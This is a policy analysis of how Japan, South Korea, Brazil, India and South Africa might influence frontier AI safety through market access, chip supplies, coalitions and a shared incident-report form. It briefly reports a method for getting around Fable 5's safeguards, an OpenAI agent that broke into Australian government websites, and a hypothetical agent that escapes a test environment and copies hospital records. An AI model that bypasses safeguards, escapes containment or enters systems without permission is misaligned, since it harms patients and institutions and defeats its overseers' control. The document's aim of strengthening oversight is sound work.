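Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania attend more of these meetings without gaining much control over them. They use "global majority" for countries in these regions that have experienced economic marginalisation, including Brazil, India and South Africa. They say these countries often have only a marginal role or sign texts that others have drafted. They want regional working groups with power to make decisions, rotating leadership, money for travel and research, and regular checks on who takes part.

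Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but Okolo and Raji found no signatory from the global majority by July 2025. Five African countries have joined the Council's older convention on data protection, but no African country helped to draft the AI convention, so any that joins will be accepting a finished text.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how the world governs AI. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that take part in none of the main international initiatives on AI.

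The five countries are not among those 118, so the argument is harder to apply to them. Brazil, India and South Africa have all chaired meetings and written first drafts. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still decide the agenda, negotiate the text and carry out the commitments, even when companies and campaigners are present. When India hosted a summit, it drafted the text and used it to ask for wider access to AI, so the weak wording on safety reflects India's priorities as well as its lack of power over American companies.

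Defenders of these meetings reply that agendas and phrases can turn into rules years later. The Seoul commitments are the best example. Sixteen months after companies made these voluntary commitments, California required the largest developers by law to publish and follow safety frameworks, and its legislators noted in the act that major developers had already made this an industry practice. New York and the EU's Code of Practice call for similar documents.

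South Korea deserves only part of the credit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so just before the Seoul summit. Britain co-hosted the summit and had already asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit. California might well have passed the same law without the Seoul summit. The Seoul summit added a deadline and brought in more companies that had not yet published a framework, including Amazon, Meta and Naver.

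The Seoul summit also led more directly to the International Network. Ten governments and the EU, including Japan and South Korea, agreed there to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network held its first meeting six months later, with Japan and South Korea as members. The UN's bodies developed in a similar way. An advisory group proposed them in 2024, and governments included them in the Global Digital Compact that September. Spain and Costa Rica, a country of about five million people with no frontier developer, led the talks that produced the resolution.

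Much of the other summit wording has had no effect. G7 officials updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process in May 2026, but the leaders left the process out of their summit texts a month later, according to Tanner and colleagues. The BRICS statement and the G20 declaration do not appear to have influenced any law or company policy, though both are recent.

The Seoul commitments had an advantage over these texts. They specified the companies, the document each had to publish and the deadline, so anyone could see who had failed. South Korea could try the same method as co-chair in New York, for example by asking developers to adopt a common incident report by the end of 2027.

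## Markets, chips and access to models

Frontier developers can ignore a summit declaration without consequence, but they would find it harder to ignore a country that closed its market to them, stopped buying their models or cut off parts for their data centres. Between them, the five countries could threaten all three measures, but none appears to have threatened any of them over AI safety. The United States, by contrast, cut off foreign users from two American models in June 2026 because of a security concern.

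| What a country could withhold | Does the government control it? | Main cost of withholding it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (India, Brazil) | Yes, through blocking orders | Its own people and companies lose the service | Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in 2024 |
| Government contracts | Yes | Ministries have fewer models to choose from | Korean ministries barred DeepSeek from work computers in 2025 |
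| Memory chips (South Korea) | Partly, through export licences | Lost exports and American retaliation | None apparent |
| Chip materials and equipment (Japan) | Partly, through export licences | The same, and customers look for other suppliers | Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019 |
| Sites and power for data centres | Yes, through permits and grid connections | Lost investment | Australia's planned conditions on power and water |

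### Users and government contracts

India had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That made it the company's largest market after the United States. In August 2025 OpenAI ranked Brazil among its top three countries by weekly users.

Many of these users pay nothing. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year worldwide and 3 percent of its 100 million Indian users pay $5 a month. It then earns $180 million a year in India, or 0.9 percent of its revenue. If India demanded an independent test that cost $5 million, the developer would lose less by paying for it than by leaving. But if India demanded a change to the model that drove away 1 percent of the developer's revenue elsewhere, complying would cost almost $200 million a year, more than it earns in India. The developer might then leave, or sell Indians an older model.

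The example leaves out future growth, which is a large part of India's appeal. OpenAI made its cheapest paid plan free there for a year from November 2025, presumably because it expected many of those users to pay later. Even so, a large market is more useful for getting companies to accept light demands, such as incident reports, than burdensome ones.

Brazil has shown that blocking a service can make a company comply. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to remove accounts or appoint a legal representative. X complied after less than six weeks. But the court wanted changes that X could make in Brazil alone, and millions of Brazilians lost the service during the block. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its app. The app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy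 policy, but neither case involved dangerous AI capabilities.

A government can set conditions on its own AI purchases without restricting anyone else's access to a model. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, suggests requiring suppliers to make AI auditable and allow human oversight. Brookings points out that World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers in some countries, but a safety condition that applies equally to every supplier should be easier to defend.

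The sums are small, though. If Japan paid $20 a month for each of the 180,000 officials with access to its GENAI service, it would spend about $43 million a year. A developer might agree to extra tests for that money mainly because Japanese banks and hospitals could then ask for the results too.

### Chips, materials and building sites

South Korea's strongest position is in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung sold roughly four-fifths of the world's supply in mid-2025, and the American company Micron sold most of the rest. Without this memory, Nvidia could not make its most powerful chips, and developers would have to train models on slower chips.

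The South Korean government could require licences for these exports, but it doesn't own the factories. A ban would hurt the country's economy, since chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. It would also hurt Nvidia and all of its customers, including Korean ones, rather than the developer that had broken a safety rule. Developers have little reason to fear a ban, because the government seems unlikely to stop the world's supply of AI chips over one company's missed 24-hour reporting deadline.

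Japan's position is similar. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips, and much of the equipment for applying it. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea, although it gave security as the reason. Korean chipmakers kept working and found other suppliers for some of what they needed. Japan had shown that it could restrict these supplies, but it had also given its customers a reason to depend on it less. It removed the last of the restrictions in 2023.

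Brookings argues that Japan, South Korea and Europe should not use these supplies as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects that even cautious efforts by these countries to develop their own AI could lead Washington to put conditions on exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage them. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so the United States could respond to a Japanese restriction by restricting Japan's own industry.

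Japan and South Korea would be more believable making an offer than a threat. They could ask for early access to new models for their safety institutes in return for commitments on supply. Both already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power, but neither appears to have linked model access to supply. Japanese officials would also have to persuade the economy ministry, which looks after chip companies, to use its influence on behalf of a small testing institute.

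Governments may find sites and electricity easier to use as leverage, since a developer needs permits before it can build. Australia is preparing the most detailed conditions. According to the law firm Gadens, large data centres there would have to pay for new power supplies and the full cost of connecting to the grid, supply at least as much electricity to the grid as they use, and avoid competing with new housing for land. These conditions don't make models safer, but a government could add a requirement to report incidents. A company that found the whole package too expensive could build in another country, and Brazil and India are trying hard to attract such projects.

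### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Washington can also act more directly, by ordering a developer to stop serving foreigners. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for reviewing models before release (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further with Anthropic.

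According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company says it could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

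The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this method had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

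The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users on 27 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The government lifted the controls three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access to both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

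A hospital in Osaka that was using Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in its network, for example, would have lost the model overnight, with no chance to object. The Japanese government had no part in the ban or its end. The hospital could still have used an older model, but the consequences would be worse if a similar order covered every model from one company. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, has a partnership with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries.

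American companies lost access to the models along with foreign users, which gave the US government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers learn to check users' nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners and last much longer.

Since the episode, a foreign government seeking access to a model may also need Washington's approval. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review system is voluntary in name only. Officials reportedly finished the system's rules in August but declined to publish them. Japan could therefore persuade a developer to launch a model in Tokyo and still have to wait for Washington to approve it under unpublished rules.

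### Britain keeps its early access

Britain learned in the autumn that its access to unreleased models also depended on the US government. Several news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had assessed them. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access after work with the US government, according to *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, an AFP report in Japan Today. He added that the institute had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not released publicly because of safety concerns.

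The outcome supports the idea that a country can earn access by being useful. Britain's institute gives developers free expert help, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was the best in the world at testing AI. But Narayan credited the result to cooperation with the US government and did not cite any legal right. Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States. The much smaller institutes of Japan and India would have less to offer if the US government asked developers to withhold models from them.

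### American trade pressure

The United States also uses trade policy against foreign digital rules. Each October, industry groups send the US Trade Representative their complaints about other countries. The office publishes its own list of trade barriers the following spring and uses it to decide what to negotiate. If a dispute continues, the office can open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows penalties such as tariffs.

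The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a count of 260 complaints by ten American technology lobby groups about rules in more than 40 countries. Limits on moving data across borders drew the most complaints, followed by taxes on digital services and rules for cloud computing. Brazil, Canada and the EU were among the main targets. Later, in October 2026, the lobby group CCIA (2026) listed 778 barriers in 76 countries, including changes to copyright law that limit AI training. The two totals count different things, so they can't be used to measure growth in complaints.

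These complaints often reach the government's list. *Map*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, finds that the Trade Representative's 2026 report criticised digital policies in 76 countries, up from 65 in 2025, including AI rules on transparency and accountability. Public Citizen describes the result as Big Tech's agenda. The companies would answer that some governments do use regulation to favour local competitors, and that objecting to this is trade officials' job.

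In a November 2025 trade deal, South Korea promised the United States that American companies in digital services "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers", as quoted by the Consumer Choice Center (2026), which lobbies against such barriers. The promise is broad enough to cover AI. For example, an American developer might object to Korea's requirement that large foreign companies appoint a domestic representative. Korea could reply that it needs someone to contact, and that Korean companies already have offices in the country.

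Brazil has faced harsher treatment. CCIA gave US officials a list of Brazilian measures in October 2024, including the suspension of X, and Trump ordered a Section 301 investigation in July 2025. Global Voices' *Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s interests* (2025) links the two. The order of events doesn't prove that CCIA caused the investigation, especially as Trump was also angry about the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. The Trade Representative later found that Brazil's practices on patents and counterfeiting were subject to penalties and took action in July 2026, according to C4IP's *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026).

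Most of this pressure concerns subjects other than the safety of advanced models. In October 2026, *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026) singled out Brazil's digital markets bill and Korean bills to control prices on delivery platforms as the emerging barriers in these two countries. Safety duties are also harder for Washington to call anti-American when California and New York have similar ones. The Brazilian AI bill's copyright payments are a more likely target. Still, a Brazilian minister with a trade dispute to settle may prefer not to start another over AI, and outsiders would see only that a bill had stalled.

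### Do weaker domestic models help?

South Korea and Japan responded to the risk of losing access by working harder on their own models. On 16 July, two weeks after the controls ended, South Korea's science minister announced a plan to train existing Korean models on security data and have a specialist cybersecurity model by the end of the year, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). The government also supports a competition between groups of Korean companies to build general-purpose models.

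Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that American export controls could return at any time and said Korea had to keep its own ability to build frontier models. But Ha wanted to review whether the national model project was still viable. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports growing doubts about how officials judge the models, who will use them and whether they can compete.

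Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, Japan's main project, which concentrates on robots and industry. According to Brookings, Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around fiscal 2030. It will train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, a cautious assumption, the cluster would perform 2.75×10^19 per second and reach Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Japan could then have a domestic developer large enough to fall under the country's planned safety law. But by 2028 a model of that size may be far behind the American ones.

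A domestic model that is weaker than a foreign one still helps a country bargain if it makes losing the foreign one less harmful. Suppose a ministry in Seoul uses an American model to translate documents. A Korean model that is a year behind can probably do the job nearly as well, so the ministry could refuse a bad contract or survive an export ban. A domestic model protects a country least in high-stakes work such as defending the power grid, where a year's lag matters more because attackers may be using the newest models.

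The case is weaker still because open-weight Chinese models only months behind the best closed ones are already free to download. A Korean model adds to Seoul's bargaining power only if it is better than these for some purpose, for example because it handles Korean better or because officials don't trust a Chinese model on a power grid. Those are good reasons to build specialised models, but weaker reasons to pay for a general-purpose one.

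Domestic models also remove only some of the dependence. Noetra's Nvidia chips would keep working if Washington stopped new exports, but Japan couldn't easily replace or add to them. A domestic model may help a government resist a bad deal, but it does little to make an American developer test more carefully. It can make safety rules harder to pass, since the government then has a national company that wants light regulation.

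### Australia puts a price on entry

Australia is testing whether a country without a frontier AI developer can make safety a condition of entering its market. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese began this effort with a speech on 15 July 2026, before the public knew of any intrusion by OpenAI's agent. He warned against leaving national security "to the control of foreign monopolies", the magazine Information Age reported. *From Principles to Power Points*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz, took the speech as a clear sign that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

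In June, OpenAI's agent broke into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It also got into three other government websites, according to a Reuters story retold in 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic向澳大利亚表态* (2026). OpenAI took three months to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and did not mention the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others at the company had.

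The plan Albanese announced on 10 November would apply to every frontier company operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that it would require security controls throughout development and use, in addition to independent evaluation and incident reporting, and that the new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

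If Parliament passes the bill, Australia will have stronger powers over frontier developers than any of the five countries has now. The duty to allow independent evaluation would go beyond South Korea's Article 32, which leaves testing to the developer. But the government has not said how large the penalties would be or set a date for introducing the bill, as EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes.

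Developers have been cooperative about the least burdensome requirement. On 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu, *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026). Kwon said that elected lawmakers should set such standards so that companies did not have to do it alone. Two weeks earlier, the same two companies had pushed back against Australia's limits on training models with creative works, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026). This is consistent with the Indian example, since reporting a breach is a small burden, while a lack of training data might affect the model everywhere.

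Both companies had another reason to be agreeable. They have promised to be major customers of several large data centres that Australian firms want to build, and those projects still need approval. Australia has only about 28 million people, so its sites and electricity may be worth more to a developer than its users. India and Brazil could learn more from what happens when an Australian regulator first asks to evaluate an unreleased model. If the developer agreed, that would show that a fairly small country can get real access by law. The developer could also refuse, launch its models late in Australia, or ask Washington to object.

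## Whether acting together would give these countries more influence

A developer that earns 1 percent of its revenue in each of five countries can afford to leave one of them if it dislikes the safety rules there. Leaving all five would cost it 5 percent. If the five governments made the same demand, the developer could also comply once instead of five times. But this would work only if every government kept to the demand, and one that dropped it might get the newest model while the others went without.

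There are four main proposals for acting together:

| Proposal | Likely members | What they would do | What they would ask of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety coalition | Canada, Britain and European countries | Agree on safety rules and perhaps create an oversight body | Compulsory testing |
| Small partnerships | Europe, Japan and South Korea, in the most detailed version | Pool industrial strengths and buy AI together | Systems that are secure, reliable and easy to replace |
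| Crisis and cyber network | The International Network's members, including Japan and South Korea | Share warnings and send experts to help | Access to models and information about threats |
| Go-between for the US and China | South Korea, Singapore and India | Audit, certify and translate between rival rules | Audits and disclosures that both sides trust |

### A coalition on safety

In June 2026, AI policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, participants thought middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, could create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development now, "nothing would happen", so Canada needed a coalition first. Another had met employees of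 American AI developers who distrusted their own government and so wanted middle powers to step in. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

Other governments have made similar plans. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that the UK would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The call does not bind developers, so each country would still have to pass a law.

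Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to win agreement on global guardrails, but thinks it needs the United States and China to take part. A coalition that requires both countries could achieve more, but either could stop it by staying out.

### Small partnerships

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) thinks no country can build everything it needs for AI and prefers small groups whose members supply different parts. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different parts of the light-based components for advanced AI chips. Members would have less reason to threaten each other because they would need each other. Liu treats Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip materials as a warning against using trade to coerce a partner.

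Brookings has a more detailed plan for Europe, Japan and South Korea. Their governments would make binding commitments to buy AI from one another's companies for services such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where security matters more than price. This would give those companies guaranteed customers and data from real use. But Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and the most plausible European and national funding sources could provide only tens of billions.

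The United States may also object to these countries acting together. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a group led by Japan and South Korea. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

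RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes an even smaller partnership, in which Britain and Canada would work together on putting AI to practical use. Such partnerships could give a country more choice of suppliers, but they would not make an American model safer unless the buyers also demanded safety tests.

### A network for emergencies

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which could find unknown software flaws, to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations. Most governments had no access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that countries could respond by aligning with one superpower or by coordinating with each other. It argues that alignment might bring some protection but would not guarantee access in a crisis.

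The International Network would coordinate crisis response as well as testing. If an AI agent began shutting down hospitals in South Korea, for example, officials there could warn Japan and ask for a team of experts. In 2017 malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to stop it. A network could not prevent every such attack, but it might more quickly find someone able to stop one.

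Chatham House also wants countries to negotiate with developers as a bloc. Developers have their own reasons to share information, since they need customers to trust them and do not want an attack to bring down the systems they depend on. This would be easier to start than a safety coalition because the members would not have to agree on an AI law first. Brazil, India and South Africa would have to join the International Network or get its warnings some other way.

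### A go-between for the United States and China

The last proposal rests on a theory from Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer, so governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI. Tran argues that this gives influence to countries with technical skill and ties to both, because they can certify systems and translate between rival sets of rules.

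Tran compares three such countries. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for security. It obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep using American equipment in their Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to adjust. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers.

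Singapore chooses its partners subject by subject. Its voluntary governance framework, first published in 2019, draws on international practice, and industry groups have used it as a template. Singapore can change partners more easily than South Korea because it relies more on data services and standards than on chip factories.

India tries to change what governments discuss. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it moved the discussion from security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds that similar language appeared in later AI negotiations.

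No audit in these cases settled a dispute between the United States and China. South Korea won relief for its own companies, and India changed the wording of texts that place few demands on developers. Singapore comes closest because it produces methods that others can use. Tran calls the comparison an initial exploration and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence or that the three governments planned these strategies.

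The superpowers can also talk without a mediator, and at their May summit in Beijing they said they would reopen government talks on AI safety. Chatham House suggests preparing backchannels in case those talks stall, but it proposes Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts, not any of these five countries.

### Leicht's case against trying

The strongest critic of these efforts is Anton Leicht. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers cannot steer the development of frontier models and that trying makes matters worse. His advice is mainly for campaigners and their funders.

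Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice implements the AI Act well. But he expects developers to ask the US government for help if they find a rule too burdensome, and he doubts that the Code's transparency requirements add much to California's. He is even more sceptical about the UN, because he cannot imagine any American government letting other countries decide what its companies may build. Supporters of international "red lines" for AI, however, say that politicians will need an agreed text once they start to worry.

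Leicht cites the EU's privacy law as an example of regulation that succeeded because it attracted little attention at first, so companies had adapted to it before much opposition formed. He also anticipates the reply that a country is only setting conditions for its own market. He argues that if a company must change how it trains a model in order to sell in a market it needs, the country is in effect regulating development.

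One paper, by Conjecture and ControlAI, does address the problem of power. Under its plan, as Leicht describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He admires the paper's honesty but thinks it shows that the aim is hopeless, because no government could back out safely and each would gain by deserting the others.

He thinks this damages safety advocates' credibility. In the United States, they have to deny that they want to import European rules. Elsewhere, they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause, and some have been reluctant to support new European computing capacity because it might create another competitor in the AI race. Ministers then stop listening to them on other subjects. The movement also has too few people and too little money to do everything.

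Leicht would put those resources into making deployment go well. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are unprepared, so he wants more work on defences against AI-enabled attacks. He also worries about job losses, because the US government can tax the companies that profit from replacing American workers, while Brazil would lose wages and tax revenue to companies based abroad. Countries that fall badly behind may also start conflicts or cut off chip supplies in desperation. Leicht still thinks a middle power that became strong enough by pursuing its own interests might eventually influence development too.

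### Replies to Leicht

Some funders disagree with Leicht about where money should go. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in 2026 for work by and about middle powers, including work on building leverage, evaluating models independently and verifying agreements between the superpowers.

A better reply is that California's law does not require anyone to report to the South Korean or Brazilian government, so a similar duty to report to them would give them information they do not have. Leicht may still be correct that European transparency adds little to California's from a global point of view.

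His warning about "European-style" rules is also weaker now. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety, so a Japanese official can ask for the documents those laws require without adopting EU rules. Developers accept some of this too. At a UN meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

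Neither reply answers Leicht's main point. Developers have mostly accepted duties to disclose, which burden them little. A demand to delay a profitable model would be much harder for them to accept, and no middle power outside the EU has the legal power to make one on safety grounds. Work on deployment cannot fully replace such a demand, because an escaped AI agent may attack a hospital that never chose to use it.

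### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues helps test how far governments have tried to do what Leicht opposes. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

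The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22 percent) are binding, and more than half of the binding ones belong to the EU and Brazil. Most of the rules already concern people who use or supply AI systems, so governments would free up fewer resources by following Leicht's advice than he suggests.

According to the abstract, only the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's Article 32 does not necessarily contradict this, because the researchers treat risk assessment and evaluation separately. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong and how serious that would be. Evaluation means measuring what a model does, for example by trying to make it write attack code. Under these definitions, Article 32 belongs with risk assessment, where the researchers count five binding Korean provisions.

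The evaluation duty that the body of the paper attributes to South Korea is in Article 30 of the same act. That article mainly supports voluntary verification and certification, and it requires companies only to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified. The abstract therefore seems more accurate than the body.

| Country | Binding provisions | Subjects covered, out of four | Provisions on incident reporting |
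|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 4 | 1, in guidance for financial companies |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 2, both in guidance on government purchasing |
| Brazil | 18 | 4 | 4, of which 3 are in the unfinished AI bill |
| India | 1 | 4 | 5, none of them for model developers |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Japan's rules may be stronger in practice than its count of zero suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and suppliers have to meet the purchasing guideline to win government contracts. Brazil's 18 come from rules for courts, elections and crimes, so the count overstates how strong the country is on frontier models.

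The researchers studied what the texts require, and mostly could not tell whether anyone complies. They left out defence, court decisions and most voluntary industry commitments. They built their categories partly from EU, OECD and G7 documents, which helps to explain why the EU covers them so completely. None of them read Korean well enough to work without AI translation. They also used an AI model to help extract most of the records, though a researcher checked each one. The results stop at 30 July, before Japan and Australia announced their planned laws.

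### Do the five have enough in common?

None of the four proposals was designed for these five countries. Japan and South Korea appear in several and India in one, while Brazil and South Africa are not among the likely members of any.

These countries are most obviously divided over the United States. Japan and South Korea are its military allies and rely on it for protection. Brazil, India and South Africa belong to BRICS with China and Russia, and Brazil and South Africa have had serious disputes with the Trump administration. If Japan joined them in making demands on American companies, it might appear to be taking sides. The draft State Department letter gives Japanese officials another reason to be careful.

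India is a BRICS member, but it also works on AI with the United States, Japan and Australia through the Quad. It could therefore explain a common proposal to both groups more easily than the other four countries could.

Their priorities differ too. Japan is most worried about cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers, and South Korea wants to catch up with the leading developers. Brazil's most contentious AI issue is copyright. India wants wider access to AI, and South Africa still needs a policy. A common position on all of these subjects would take years to negotiate and would probably be vague.

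Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Dependence is a reason to cooperate, but it also makes it easier for a great power to draw each country away from the group with a trade concession or early access to a model. The five would therefore do better to choose a narrow task that places little burden on developers and does not require anyone to choose between Washington and Beijing. Other countries could join them, and Australia, which is planning its own reporting duty, would be a more useful first partner than South Africa.

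### One incident report for five countries

Suppose an American developer finds out that one of its AI agents left a test environment and got into hospital booking systems in Osaka, Busan, Recife, Pune and Durban through the same software flaw. The agent copied patients' records in Osaka and did no visible harm in the other four cities. The developer may have to inform California, but it has no clear duty to tell all five countries.

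At the September meeting, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. For this incident, a common form could include the model's name and version, when the agent escaped, which systems it entered, which flaw it used, whether it was still active, and whom to call. Officials could build on the 29 criteria the OECD has already proposed for such reports.

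Each country would still need a law that makes the developer send the form:

| Country | Law that could carry the report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The notice on Article 32, which would require a first report within 24 hours | A final notice, and a decision that Article 32 applies to the model |
| Japan | The planned bill on advanced AI | A vote in the Diet and a definition of a serious incident |
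| Brazil | Bill 2338 | A vote in Congress and a deadline, which the bill leaves to regulators |
| India | Existing rules on cyber incidents, with a six-hour deadline, or the promised AI law | A clear duty on the company that built the model |
| South Africa | A new law, since POPIA covers only personal data | Almost everything |

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. The five countries could keep different deadlines and penalties. A developer that sent a short first notice within six hours and a fuller account later could meet the strictest deadline without writing five separate reports.

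They would have to agree on what must be reported, though. If they required reports only after serious harm, Osaka would hear about the agent, but Recife might not. None of the twenty jurisdictions requires near misses to be reported. The five could solve much of this problem by requiring a report whenever a model enters a computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. South Korea could still ask for reports on other harms, such as violations of basic rights.

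Somebody would also have to read the reports together. The hospital in Durban might dismiss a strange login as a minor fault, but an official who saw all five reports would notice that the agent had used the same flaw each time. No jurisdiction in the mapping has given a body that job. The Japanese and Korean safety institutes could do it, but the five governments would first need rules on secrecy, because the reports would describe flaws that hospitals had not yet fixed, and a leak could show criminals how to get into their systems.

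Penalties would vary by country, and South Africa would have none. Schwab and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which a country shares its records of serious incidents with the EU's AI Office so that the Office can use its own powers. The Office might not act on an incident outside Europe, but it would have good reason to ask questions if hospitals in Lyon used the same booking software.

This plan holds up against most of Leicht's objections. It would help hospitals defend themselves, which he wants, and it would not require the developer to train its models differently. The five countries would not have to wait for each other either. If South Korea and Japan made the report compulsory, the developer could send copies to Brazil, India and South Africa with little extra work, though it could choose not to until those countries had their own laws requiring the report.
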